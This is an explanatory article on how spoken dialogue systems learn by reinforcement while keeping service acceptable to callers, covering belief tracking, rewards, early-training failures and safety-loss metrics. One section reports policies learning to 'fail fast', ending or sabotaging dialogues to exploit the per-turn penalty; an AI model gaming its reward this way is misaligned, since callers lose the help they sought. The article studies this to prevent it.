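# Keeping spoken dialogue systems acceptable to users while they learn by reinforcement

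## How a spoken dialogue system learns what to say

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that talks with a person to carry out a task, such as finding a restaurant, reading out bus times or guiding a caller through a modem repair. Companies first used these systems in call centres to save on human operators, and phone assistants such as Apple's Siri later brought them to a wider public. In a conventional system, a designer draws a flow chart that fixes the reply to each thing a caller might say. A statistical system instead learns what to say by reinforcement learning. It tries different replies, receives a numerical score for how each conversation went, and shifts towards the replies that led to high scores. If it learns while serving the public, its mistakes affect real callers, who may stop calling if the service is bad. Safe dialogue learning is the study of how a system can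 improve from live calls while keeping its service acceptable to callers.

### One enquiry, step by step

Suppose a caller asks a restaurant information line for Chinese food in the centre of town. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, often with errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts the word error rate at 15% to 30% in places such as public spaces and cars. The recogniser therefore passes on a ranked list of guesses, each with a confidence score. A language understanding component reduces each guess to a dialogue act, a short formal record of what the caller meant, such as "inform: food = Chinese, area = centre".

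The belief tracker combines this new evidence with what the caller said earlier and with the system's last question. It outputs the belief state, which consists of a probability distribution over what the caller wants and a record of the dialogue so far. The dialogue policy maps the belief state to the system's next action. A language generation component then turns the action into a sentence, and a synthesiser speaks it.

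Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Supplementary Materials for Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue*, lay out the belief state slot by slot, a slot being one attribute of a restaurant, such as its area. Each slot that a caller can search by has a probability for every candidate value, and one more for the possibility that the caller has not mentioned the slot yet. With invented numbers, the state after the caller's first sentence might be this:

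| Slot | Likeliest value | Second value | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | centre, 0.85 | north, 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food | Chinese, 0.55 | Japanese, 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Price range | cheap, 0.05 | expensive, 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Name | any name, 0.02 | – | 0.98 |

The policy of Chen and colleagues chooses among sixteen actions. It can ask the caller to repeat; request a value for area, food or price range; confirm the most likely value of any of the four slots; ask the caller to select between two values of a slot; or offer a venue that matches one, two, three or four of the caller's constraints. These are summary actions, which means that the policy picks only the type of action and fixed rules fill in the details. For example, "confirm food" becomes "Did you want Chinese food?" when Chinese is the most likely value. Summary actions are used because the full problem is so large. Young and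 colleagues point out that even a moderately sized system can have more than 10¹⁰ possible states, and as many actions and observations.

A hand-written policy makes this choice using probability thresholds. Under one rule from Chen and colleagues, the system asks the user to confirm any value whose probability is at least 0.1 and below 0.6. In this example, it would ask the user to confirm the food but not the area.

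Suppose the recogniser outputs "yes" for the caller's answer, and this output has probability 0.9 if the caller did ask for Chinese food and 0.1 otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to sum to one. Chinese rises from 0.55 to about 0.92, and Japanese falls from 0.25 to about 0.05. The same calculation helps callers who repeat themselves, because a correct guess that keeps appearing in the recogniser's list gains probability even if it never comes first.

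### Rewards, returns and Q-values

A learning system has to discover when to confirm and when to offer. Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the system can only infer the caller's goal from noisy evidence. "Markov" means that the next state of the dialogue is assumed to depend only on the present state and the system's action, not on how the dialogue reached the present state.

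At each turn the system is in some belief state *b*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, which is just a number. The return is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the dialogue:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Dialogues are short, so researchers usually set it to 1, which makes the return the sum of the rewards. The Q-value, Q(*b*, *a*), is the return the system can expect if it takes action *a* in belief state *b* and follows its policy from then on. If the system has correct Q-values for the best possible policy, it only needs to take the action with the highest one.

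What the system learns then depends on the reward. Gašić and Young (2014), in *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation*, used the common form, which is 20 points for a successful dialogue and 0 for a failed one, minus the number of turns. If the caller above confirms the food, hears an offer, asks for the phone number and says goodbye, the dialogue takes four turns and the return is 20 − 4 = 16. If another caller spends nine turns correcting the system and hangs up without a restaurant, the return is 0 − 9 = −9. Returns from different papers may not be directly comparable. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *Optimisation for POMDP-based Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did not subtract a point for the final turn, so the same two dialogues would have returns of 17 and −8.

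This reward sets an exchange rate between a caller's time and a caller's success. One extra turn costs 1 point and success is worth 20, so a further question pays for itself only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The belief state in the table shows how that works out. Treat the area as settled, and count an offer as a success only if the food is what the caller asked for. Offering a Chinese restaurant at once takes one turn and succeeds with probability 0.55:

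Q(offer) = 0.55 × 20 − 1 = 10

Confirming first takes two turns. With probability 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495 the caller wants Chinese food and the recogniser's output is "yes". With probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 the caller wants Japanese food and the output is "no", after which Japanese is the best remaining guess and the system offers that. The two cases add up to a success probability of 0.72:

Q(confirm) = 0.72 × 20 − 2 = 12.4

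So the question is worth asking. It would not be if Chinese had started with a probability of 0.9 and the rest had been split evenly between the other two readings. Chinese would then still be the most likely food even after a "no", so the answer would not change the offer, and the extra turn would reduce the expected return from 17 to 16.

That sum is easy only because the example supplies all the probabilities, whereas a live system has to estimate its Q-values from experience. In one of the simpler methods that Young and colleagues review, the system divides the belief states into regions, and for each region and action it averages the returns of the past dialogues in which it took that action there. It also has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one it currently rates best, because otherwise it would never learn how good the alternatives are. Designers typically set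 the rate of exploration high at first, when the averages are based on the fewest dialogues, and lower it as learning goes on.

### The Cambridge restaurant task

Much of the research on live policy learning used one task, a telephone line that helps callers find a restaurant in Cambridge, England. In Gašić and Young's version, the database holds about 150 restaurants with eight slots each. The full belief state covers 25 concepts, each with between 3 and 150 possible values, and the researchers reduced it to 129 features for the policy to work from. There are 16 summary actions, and a dialogue lasts at most 30 turns.

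A slightly different version of the task, in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016), also had about 150 venues, but with six slots. Callers could search by food, area and price range, and could ask for the phone number, address and postcode once the system had found a venue. Chen and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used a similar restaurant task in which callers could also search by name.

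Most of the human callers in these experiments were paid workers, not people looking for somewhere to eat in Cambridge. Gašić and Young recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and told each of them what kind of restaurant to look for. Sometimes no such restaurant existed, and the caller had to settle for an alternative, such as Chinese food instead of Vietnamese. Assigning goals let the researchers check whether the system met them. But a paid worker has a reason to stay on the line that an ordinary caller lacks, so experiments like these are a better guide to how often a learning system fails than to how many callers it would drive away.

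### Recorded dialogues, simulated users and live users

Of the three sources of experience for a policy, recorded dialogues are the easiest on users, because nobody has to put up with the system's mistakes while it learns from them. However, a recording shows only what followed from the actions the earlier operator took. Young and colleagues note that it can be hard to find a collection varied enough to teach a policy much different from the one that produced the recordings. Su and colleagues add that a human operator may not have acted optimally, especially when the recogniser makes many errors.

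A user simulator, a program that plays the caller, can react to anything the system tries. It can also supply the roughly 100,000 dialogues that the standard algorithms reviewed in 2013 needed to optimise a policy. However, the policy learns to suit the simulator. Young and colleagues warn that a policy will exploit any inconsistency in the simulated behaviour, so it can score well in simulation but perform poorly in the field.

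Designers wanted systems to learn from live users because their calls have the real distribution of requests, accents and background noise, and there is some direct evidence that this helps. Gašić and Young trained one policy on about 1,000 dialogues with paid callers, and test callers then rated 96.8% of its dialogues successful. The best of four simulator-trained policies reached 93.5%, even though each had trained on ten or a hundred times as many dialogues. The margin is modest and comes from about 400 test calls per policy.

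Companies nonetheless stayed with hand-written rules. In 2016, Su and colleagues gave poor performance early in training as one reason. Even with algorithms designed to learn from few dialogues, they wrote, the first callers got bad service, and most commercial developers preferred something stable. But hand-written rules are expensive to write and work poorly when speech is misrecognised. Young and colleagues report a 2010 public trial on a bus information line in Pittsburgh, in which a hand-coded system refined over years did slightly better than two POMDP-based systems when recognition was good. When recognition was poor, both POMDP systems held up better, despite a much shorter development time. Neither result concerns learning during the trial, but they help explain why a company might want a statistical system even if it hesitates to let one learn on its customers.

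### What "safe" means

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, define the safety of a learning dialogue system as its ability to keep its performance above an acceptable level during on-line training. By this definition, a system that fails its callers for a month is unsafe even if its final policy is excellent. A system that puts off its first users may also never collect the dialogues it needs to improve. Chen and colleagues treat efficiency, meaning how quickly the policy reaches a satisfactory level, as a separate requirement. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Affordable On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, add that the process must be economical.

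Elsewhere in dialogue research, "safe" has a different meaning. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, call a behaviour safe if it causes no offensive or harmful effects to the people in the conversation. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it posted racial slurs picked up from its training material. A restaurant line that chooses among sixteen action types and fills in the details by rule can hardly insult anyone, but it is still unsafe in Chen and colleagues' sense if it fails six callers in ten. Both meanings apply when bad service can injure someone, as with the medical systems that Henderson and colleagues discuss, where a wrong answer about managing diabetes is both a failed dialogue and a danger to the patient.

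Safe reinforcement learning, which covers robots and many other systems besides dialogue, has two broad approaches, a division Henderson and colleagues take from a 2015 survey by García and Fernández. One approach changes the objective, so that the system no longer simply maximises the average return. On the restaurant line, a designer could score a failed dialogue at −20 instead of zero, or accept only policies that fail fewer than one caller in ten. The other approach keeps the objective but changes the exploration, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk to control which actions the system tries while it learns. A rule might forbid it to offer a restaurant before the caller has mentioned any slot, or a person might take over when a dialogue is going wrong.

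The choice between restricting exploration and penalizing failure more heavily matters a good deal early in training. A restriction applies from the first call, but a heavier penalty does nothing for the first caller because the system must still learn from live dialogues which actions lead to failure.

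## Why a policy trained on few dialogues behaves badly

A dialogue system that starts learning on live calls, with no earlier experience, will fail many of its first callers. Six causes contribute to this, and it helps to distinguish them because fixing one may not fix the others. Reducing random exploration, for example, does nothing about a noisy telephone line.

### Random choices at the start

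Before training, a policy has no basis for preferring one action to another. Su, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management*, treat a policy that draws uniformly from its 14 actions as the average starting point of any learning system. A caller who asks such a policy for Chinese food might be asked to repeat the request, then to name the restaurant, then to choose between two price ranges. A neural network that always takes its top-rated action can be just as bad. Its initial weights are random, so its first Q-values are arbitrary, and it may choose the same unsuitable action turn after turn.

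How often a random policy succeeds depends on the task. Suppose a dialogue takes six turns and a single unsuitable action ruins it. If 7 of the 14 possible actions are suitable at each turn, a random policy succeeds once in 64 dialogues. If only 3 are suitable, it succeeds about once in 10,000. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) simulated a task of the harder kind, film booking with 39 possible actions, and a learner that explored at random had no successes in thousands of dialogues.

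Callers on the restaurant task can often recover from a wasted turn, and the results there are milder. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching*, tested policies after 500 simulated dialogues. The success rate was nearly 70% with a teacher's help, which they describe as 22.4% higher than without it. The policy without a teacher therefore succeeded in about 47% of dialogues if they mean percentage points, or about 57% if they mean a relative increase.

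### What exploration costs callers

Exploration adds random actions on top of the policy's own mistakes. Su and colleagues began with a 30% chance of a random draw at each turn and lowered it to zero over 3,500 training dialogues. One draw in 14 lands on the top-rated action anyway, so the chance that a given turn departs from it is

0.3 × 13/14 ≈ 0.279

The chance that a six-turn dialogue contains at least one such departure is

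1 − (1 − 0.279)⁶ ≈ 0.86

So about 86% of the first callers would get at least one action that the policy did not rate best. When the chance of a random draw has halved to 15%, 59% still would. If the chance falls steadily and every dialogue takes six turns, roughly 1,900 of the 3,500 callers would get at least one such action.

Random exploration doesn't harm every caller. A needless confirmation adds only one turn, and sometimes the random action is the better one. But the current caller risks a worse conversation so that later callers can benefit, and a system that picks actions at random does so without regard to how much damage they could do. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, explored at random with NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. They wrote that this required exceptional care in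 choosing the actions allowed at each point, because every random choice had to make sense to the caller.

### Reward that comes only at the end

The policy learns whether a dialogue succeeded only when it is over. The caller from the previous section spends nine turns correcting the system and hangs up, for a return of −9. Suppose the system rightly confirmed the food on turn two, but ruined the call on turn five by offering a restaurant in the wrong part of town. A method that averages returns records −8 for the confirmation and −5 for the offer, because fewer turns remained after the offer. Judged by these returns alone, the confirmation looks worse than the offer.

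The method can correct this only by comparing the dialogue with others in which the system reached the same belief states but took different actions. If dialogues usually recover after an offer in the right area, the −5 will eventually look poor by comparison. A new system has few such dialogues to compare. It can also make the opposite error, giving a pointless question a share of the credit when the dialogue happens to succeed.

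Some dialogues fail through no fault of the policy. Raux, Bohus and colleagues listened to 102 calls to Let's Go, a phone line that gives bus times to the public in Pittsburgh, and found turn-taking problems in 85% of them (*Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, 2006). For example, the system might stop mid-sentence because it mistook a noise for the caller's voice. Such problems were the main cause of breakdown in about 10% of the dialogues, or about a fifth of all failures. A policy that chooses what to say cannot prevent these breakdowns, but the reward penalizes whatever it said. Callers also add noise to the reward when they misreport whether they got what they wanted.

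### Why failing quickly can pay

Designers subtract a point per turn to keep dialogues short. Until a policy first succeeds, this penalty may be the only difference in reward between one failed dialogue and another, and it favours the shortest. *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a system that plans trips by booking flights and hotels. The reward was 120 for success and −60 for failure, plus −1 for every turn. When most of the training dialogues had failed, the policy could easily learn to "fail fast" by ending the dialogue immediately.

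The returns show why a policy trained on few dialogues behaves badly. The restaurant column uses the reward from the previous section, which gives 20 points for success and none for failure, and subtracts 1 point per turn.

| Outcome | Return, restaurant line | Return, trip planning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after 1 turn | −1 | −61 |
| Fails after 9 turns | −9 | −69 |
| Fails after 20 turns | −20 | −80 |
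| Succeeds after 9 turns | 11 | 111 |

Until a dialogue succeeds, the training data contain no evidence that success earns a higher reward than failure, so the best choice available to the policy is to fail after one turn. The sooner it ends its dialogues, the less likely one is to succeed.

A few successes may not be enough to change this. On the restaurant line, a nine-turn attempt that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected return of 20*p* − 9, which is better than the −1 for giving up only if *p* is above 40%. A policy that succeeds less often gets a higher return by giving up, so the reward is at fault as well as the lack of data. Under the reward of Peng and colleagues, even a 20-turn attempt is worth making once its chance of success passes about 11%. A larger reward for success weakens the incentive to give up, but it has no effect on a policy that has never received it. Lipton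 and colleagues found that adding a single successful dialogue to the stored experiences could be enough to start learning.

Many restaurant dialogue systems cannot hang up at will, but they can still shorten a failing dialogue by saying things that make the caller hang up.

### Unreliable values in rarely seen states

Suppose that in some belief state, confirming leads to success 70% of the time and offering at once 60% of the time. If success is worth 20 points and we ignore the penalty per turn, confirming is better by 2 points on average. But each dialogue returns either 0 or 20 points, so averages over a few dialogues vary widely. It takes about 180 tries of each action before the difference is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance. After only five tries of each, the worse action has the higher average about a quarter of the time,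 and the two are tied about another quarter.

Common requests reach 180 tries long before unusual ones do. Singh and colleagues point out that even random exploration visits some states more often than others, so estimates for the rarely visited states are less accurate. The system's responses to unusual requests may therefore still be close to guesswork when it already handles ordinary ones decently.

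The policy turns small errors in these estimates into large changes of behaviour, because it takes whichever action has the highest value, however narrow the lead. Suppose confirming has averaged a return of 12.0 over 50 dialogues and offering has averaged 11.9. If the next dialogue with a confirmation happens to end in a return of −9, the average for confirming drops to about 11.6, and every later caller who reaches this state hears an offer instead of a question.

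In a system that keeps a separate average for each state, an update changes only that state's value. A neural network uses the same weights to compute the values of all states, so an update prompted by one dialogue can also change decisions in states that the dialogue never reached. Su and colleagues saw this kind of instability in a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. It learned from relatively few dialogues, but when they tested it after every 200 simulated training dialogues, its success rate was highly unstable at some points. They explain that better value estimates do not guarantee a better policy. A policy that has been doing well can therefore get worse again, so later callers can get bad service as well as the first ones.

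Picking the action with the highest estimated value also favours actions whose value is overestimated. If 14 actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate will on average be about 3.4 points too high. Large overestimates are most likely for actions that have been tried only a few times. A deep Q-network then uses these inflated values to estimate the value of earlier turns, so the error spreads backwards through the dialogue.

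### How recognition errors add to what must be learned

If the recogniser never made a mistake, each of the three search slots on the restaurant line would be either known or unknown, giving 2³ = 8 combinations. With errors, the system must also handle recognised values that may be wrong. If each slot can be unknown, doubtful or confident, there are 3³ = 27 combinations, and there are many more possible belief states in a real system.

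Suppose a system handles each combination separately and has collected 1,000 dialogues of six turns, or 6,000 turns in all. If the turns are spread evenly over 14 actions, each action is tried about 54 times in each of the 8 combinations, but only about 16 times in each of the 27. Both figures are far short of 180. In practice the turns are spread unevenly, so some combinations have hardly any data. Learning methods partly make up for this by applying what they learn in one state to similar states, but they risk carrying over mistakes as well.

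Researchers usually simulate such errors. The toolkit in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) corrupts what the simulated user meant and gives the policy a ranked list of guesses with confidence scores. In the experiments of *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems* (2017), a learned policy succeeded in 90% of simulated dialogues without errors, 79% at an error rate of 10% and 76% at 20%, and the dialogues also grew longer. The hand-written policy in the same tests fell from 41% to 12%. Errors therefore hurt both kinds of policy, but they also make a learning system serve users poorly for longer, because it needs more dialogues to learn the same task.

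Live calls can be much harder than these simulations. In the first month of Let's Go, Raux and colleagues measured an average word error rate of 64.3% over 586 dialogues. Above 10%, success fell almost linearly as the error rate rose. Word error rates are not directly comparable with the error rates in the simulations, because a system can miss several words and still recognize the name of a bus stop. But the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on forecasts of early live performance based on clean simulated input.

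### A policy that keeps asking the caller to repeat

In a simulated restaurant task, Chang and colleagues found that a half-trained policy tended to ask the user to repeat whenever the confidence score for the last utterance was not high. It kept asking until the user ended the dialogue.

Asking once would have been sensible, and *Diluted Near-Optimal Expert Demonstrations for Guiding Dialogue Stochastic Policy Optimisation* (2020) offers a likely reason for the repetition. Some actions leave the state of the dialogue unchanged. If the second attempt is as unclear as the first, the belief state hardly changes, and a policy that always takes its top-rated action will choose the same one again. A person would notice that the question had not worked and try something else. The policy can do so only if the belief state records the failed attempt and the policy has been trained to use that record.

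The per-turn penalty also helps to hide the problem. Chang and colleagues trained their network to estimate two parts of the Q-value separately: the penalties for the remaining turns and the reward for success. Between the first and second turns of this dialogue, the expected reward for success fell, but the expected number of remaining turns fell too, which reduced the expected penalty and left the total about the same.

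### From bad service to too little data

Chang and colleagues argue that these failures perpetuate themselves. A poor policy gives callers a bad experience, so some stay away, the system collects fewer dialogues, and the policy stays poor for longer. They say designers cannot remove callers' self-interest, so designers can break the loop only by improving early behaviour or speeding up learning. Chen and colleagues put early behaviour first, reasoning that even a very efficient algorithm needs callers to learn from.

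Simulations by Chang and colleagues give some support to the last link in the loop, that less data prolongs bad service. Without a teacher, their policy needed about 3,200 dialogues to reach a 70% success rate. When only 30% of the simulated users reported whether the dialogue had succeeded, the policy did not reach that rate within 10,000 dialogues. A phone line with 50 calls a night, about as many as Let's Go received, would take nine weeks to collect 3,200 dialogues, or eighteen weeks if half its callers stopped calling.

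Neither group's experiments could test the claim that bad service leads to fewer callers. A simulated user may end a dialogue early, but the simulator supplies the next one regardless of how many have failed. The claim is about how people behave, so the evidence for it has to come from real callers.

Let's Go fits this claim least well. During its first year, the system gathered enough information to give an answer in only about half of the dialogues that lasted six turns or more. Raux and colleagues checked a sample and found that 79% of these completed dialogues were successful. Together these figures suggest that about four in ten serious attempts succeeded, no better than the half-trained policies in the restaurant simulations. Yet traffic held steady at 40 to 60 calls a night, and in March 2006 it was about 10% higher than a year before, which the researchers took as a possible sign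 of returning users.

This evidence has limits. Let's Go answered only at night and in the early morning, when no human operators were on duty. Before it opened, callers at those hours got a recorded message telling them to ring back later. People with no alternative may put up with a great deal. The figures also count calls rather than callers, so someone who fails and dials again adds to the traffic, and new callers can replace those who have given up. About 10% of calls ended before a single turn, too early for the caller to be reacting to a failed dialogue.

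*Analyzing Temporal Transition of Real User's Behaviors in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Komatani, Kawahara and Okuno, 2007) analyses 34 months of calls to a Kyoto bus phone line, whose logged phone numbers made it possible to follow individual callers. It fits a curve to the success rate of each of the 12 callers who had used the line more than 50 times. One caller's curve rises from zero to 89%, and another's from about 10% to 87%. These people kept calling despite repeated failure at first, and succeeded more often as they got used to the system. But anyone who gave up after two bad calls could not have been among the 12, so the study shows that some people persist but not how many give up.

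*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), which comes closest to asking users directly, reports from interviews and a survey that they often stop using a voice assistant for the task that failed, then return to similar use after a short time. This supports a weaker version of the loop, in which callers withdraw temporarily and only from certain tasks. Their withdrawal could still slow learning, because the system would lose data on the requests it handles worst.

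Neither bus line was learning by reinforcement at the time, and callers had no other way to get the same information at that hour. Callers to a restaurant line can search the web instead, and callers to some call centres can ask for a human operator. The loop is more plausible in those settings, but direct evidence would require a company to let a policy learn on its callers and record how many called again after a failed dialogue.

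## Set a minimum level of service and measure how far training falls below it

A company rarely knows how many callers it will lose through bad service, but it can set a minimum success rate and add up how far the system falls short of it while learning. Researchers seldom measured this shortfall before 2017. Chen and colleagues noted that most earlier evaluations concentrated on final performance, the success rate after the policy has settled. That figure excludes the calls made while the system was still learning.

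The success rate late in training can miss bad service that came earlier. In their own simulations, they trained two policies with the same algorithm, but first had one of them imitate 500 dialogues conducted by hand-written rules. Over the last 2,000 of 10,000 training dialogues, the success rates were almost identical, at 72.6% with imitation and 72.7% without. But the safety loss, which measures bad service over the whole of training, was 177 with imitation and 1,021 without.

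At first researchers compared training runs by eye. In their April 2017 paper on companion teaching, Chen and colleagues plotted the success rate over the previous 1,000 dialogues and called a method safe if the curve stayed high. Chang and colleagues objected that nobody can tell by eye which of two crossing curves is safer. In September 2017 the Shanghai researchers published two papers, each with a formula to replace judging by eye.

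### Safety loss and the Risk Index

The safety loss adds up the shortfall at every dialogue during training:

Safety loss = Σ max(0, *A* − *s*ₑ)

Here *A* is the acceptable level and *s*ₑ is the success rate at dialogue number *e*. If *A* is 0.65, a dialogue at which *s*ₑ is 0.45 adds 0.20 to the loss, and one at which it is 0.70 adds nothing.

Suppose a new system succeeds in 45% of its first 200 dialogues. Its success rate then rises in a straight line, reaches 65% at dialogue 1,000 and stays there. On a graph, the loss is the area between the training curve and a horizontal line at 0.65. The first 200 dialogues form a rectangle and the next 800 form a triangle:

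0.20 × 200 + ½ × 0.20 × 800 = 40 + 80 = 120

A system exactly at the acceptable level would fail about 350 of its first 1,000 callers. This one fails about 470, so its loss is 120 extra failed dialogues.

The Risk Index of Chang and colleagues is the same area, written as an integral. They describe risk as having two parts, how far the success rate falls below the level and how long it stays there. Because the index multiplies the two, a loss of 120 can mean 600 dialogues at 20 points below the level or 6,000 dialogues at 2 points below. Callers would hardly notice a 2-point shortfall, but a 20-point shortfall might make them stop calling. A designer should therefore report the lowest success rate along with the total.

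Chen and colleagues compare the safety loss to the integral of absolute error, which engineers use to add up how far a controlled quantity, such as a temperature, strays from its target. That integral counts errors in both directions, but the safety loss counts only shortfalls. If the system in the example later succeeds in 75% of 1,200 dialogues, it gains 120 successes over a system at the acceptable level, but its safety loss is still 120. This makes sense if the aim is to protect callers, because later improvements don't help those who have already given up. A company that cares only about the total number of successful calls would consider the two systems equal.

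### How quickly the policy learns

Chen and colleagues measure speed separately, with the efficiency loss:

Efficiency loss = Σ *e* × max(0, *I* − *s*ₑ)

*I* is an ideal level, higher than the acceptable one. Each shortfall is multiplied by the dialogue's number, so a gap of 10 points adds 10 at dialogue 100 and 500 at dialogue 5,000. Later shortfalls count more on the reasoning that people can forgive early mistakes if the system improves quickly.

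This weighting makes the efficiency loss almost useless as a measure of early service. If the system from the example keeps its success rate at 0.65 until dialogue 10,000 and the ideal level is 0.75, the first 1,000 dialogues add about 91,000 to the efficiency loss, while the other 9,000 add about 4.95 million. Less than 2% of the total comes from the first 1,000 dialogues, when callers got the worst service.

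Two policies can therefore have similar safety losses but very different efficiency losses. Among the policies that Chen and colleagues trained without a teacher, a standard deep Q-network had a safety loss of 1,043, close to the 1,021 of the policy without a head start. But its efficiency loss was 5.3 million, compared with 3.0 million for the other policy, partly because its success rate settled at 68.4%.

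Chang and colleagues instead ask how many dialogues the policy needs to reach a target success rate. Success rates fluctuate so much that a policy may cross the target several times, so they first fit a smooth curve to the test results:

f(*t*) = *a* − *b* · exp(−(*t*/*c*)²)

After *t* dialogues the fitted success rate is f(*t*). It starts at *a* − *b* and approaches *a* as training goes on, and a smaller *c* means a faster rise. The Hitting Time is the point at which the curve reaches the target τ:

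Hitting Time = *c* · √ln(*b* / (*a* − τ))

With *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.30 and *c* = 2,000, the curve starts at 0.45 and levels off at 0.75. For a target of 0.70, the Hitting Time is 2,000 × √ln 6, or about 2,680 dialogues.

The Hitting Time depends heavily on *a*, the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. If *a* is 0.71 and the curve still starts at 0.45, the Hitting Time rises to about 3,610. If *a* is at or below the target, the curve never reaches the target and has no Hitting Time. Chang and colleagues record such cases as "Unacceptably Large Time".

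A short Hitting Time does not guarantee good service during training. One teaching scheme that Chang and colleagues tested cut the Risk Index from 203 to 56 but lengthened the Hitting Time from about 3,200 dialogues to 4,350. This may be partly because they computed the Risk Index from training dialogues, in which a teacher could step in, and the Hitting Time from separate tests of the policy. A teacher can protect callers during training even if the policy learns slowly.

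### How much of the loss is noise

Each dialogue either succeeds or fails, so nobody can observe a success rate of 0.65 at a single dialogue. Researchers estimate it from a window of recent dialogues. Chang and colleagues used the last 250, and Chen and colleagues the last 1,000. With a true success rate of 65%, the 95% margin of error for 250 dialogues is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 250) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. A system that really succeeds 65% of the time will often appear to succeed 61% or 69% of the time.

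The safety loss counts low estimates and ignores high ones, so these errors do not cancel out. For a system exactly at the acceptable level, noise adds about 0.4 standard errors to the loss per dialogue on average. One standard error is about 0.030 here, so the false loss is about 0.012 per dialogue, or 120 over 10,000 dialogues, which is as large as the real loss in the worked example. The problem mostly affects systems close to the acceptable level, since a system 15 points above it will almost never appear to fall below it.

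A wider window reduces the noise but can hide a short breakdown. Suppose the acceptable success rate is 65%, and a policy succeeds in 70% of dialogues until a faulty update cuts this to 30% for 100 dialogues. The true safety loss is (0.65 − 0.30) × 100 = 35. But the success rate over a window of 1,000 dialogues falls only to about 66%, so the measured loss is zero.

In simulation, researchers can reduce the noise by repeating the training. Chang and colleagues averaged their curves over eight runs, which reduces the margin for a 250-dialogue window to about 2 points. But averaging the curves before adding up the shortfalls can hide bad runs. If half the runs have a 75% success rate and half have 55%, the average curve is at 65% and shows no loss, even though callers in half the runs would have had poor service. It is better to compute the loss for each run and then average the losses.

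A live phone line has only one run, but its operator can estimate the false loss by simulating a system that performs exactly at the acceptable level and applying the same window to it. A measured loss well above the simulated one is evidence of bad service.

### Choosing the acceptable level

The two papers of September 2017 used different settings:

| Setting | Chang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
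|---|---|---|
| Acceptable level | 0.65 | 0.695 |
| Target or ideal level | 0.70 | 0.749 |
| Window | 250 dialogues | 1,000 dialogues |
| Runs | 8 | 40 |
| Loss without a teacher | 203 | 1,043 |

The level does not explain all of the fivefold difference in the last row, because the networks and other settings also differed. But changing the level alone can greatly change the safety loss. A policy that stays at 68% for 10,000 dialogues has no safety loss at a level of 0.65, and a loss of 150 at a level of 0.695. Researchers should therefore report results for several levels, to show whether the ranking of methods depends on the level chosen.

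Chang and colleagues set the minimum at 0.65 for their experiments and suggested that a real application could determine it from a user study. Chen and colleagues used the success rate of the hand-written rules that served as the system's teacher. If a company is replacing such rules, a system that stays above this minimum serves callers at least as well, on average, as the old one did.

However, the old system may be a poor standard. Chen and colleagues later studied where a trained policy disagreed with their rules, and revised the rules, raising the success rate from 69.5% to 75.3%. If that higher rate had been the minimum, all eight training methods they had compared would have finished training below it, by 0.2 to 6.9 points.

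The old system's success rate is also an estimate. If a company measures 70% over 1,000 calls, the margin of error is about 3 points, and moving the minimum level by 3 points can change the safety loss by up to 300 over 10,000 dialogues. The company should measure the old system on the same kinds of calls that the new one will receive, ideally by randomly assigning calls to the two systems during the same weeks.

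Developers could base the minimum level on a user study of what callers will tolerate. *Subjective quality evaluation of telephone services based on spoken dialogue systems* (2003), a recommendation by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a starting point. It describes how to run experiments with telephone dialogue systems and includes questionnaires about perceived quality. For text chatbots, ITU (2022) recommends having participants carry out a realistic task and then rate the system, including its overall acceptability.

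These ratings must still be converted into a success rate. Möller (2002), in *A New Taxonomy for the Quality of Telephone Services Based on Spoken Dialogue Systems*, separates measurements of the system from the quality that users perceive, and the study would have to find how the two are related. A designer could build test systems that fail 20%, 35% or 50% of calls, have each participant make ten calls to one of them, and then ask whether they would use the service again. The acceptable level might be the lowest success rate at which 80% of participants say yes. Each participant would need to make several calls because a single call would show them only whether that call worked.

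The minimum level of service callers will accept also depends on their alternatives. Let's Go's night-time callers had previously heard only a recorded message, so even a system that failed half of them was an improvement. A bank whose callers can reach a human operator would need a much higher minimum.

### Callers hidden by the average

A system can stay above the minimum level on average and still serve some callers badly. Suppose 80% of callers succeed 72% of the time, and the other 20%, whose accent the recogniser handles poorly, succeed 45% of the time. The overall success rate is 66.6%, so the safety loss is zero if the minimum is 65%. The loss for the second group alone is 0.20 per dialogue, or 40 for every 1,000 calls from all callers.

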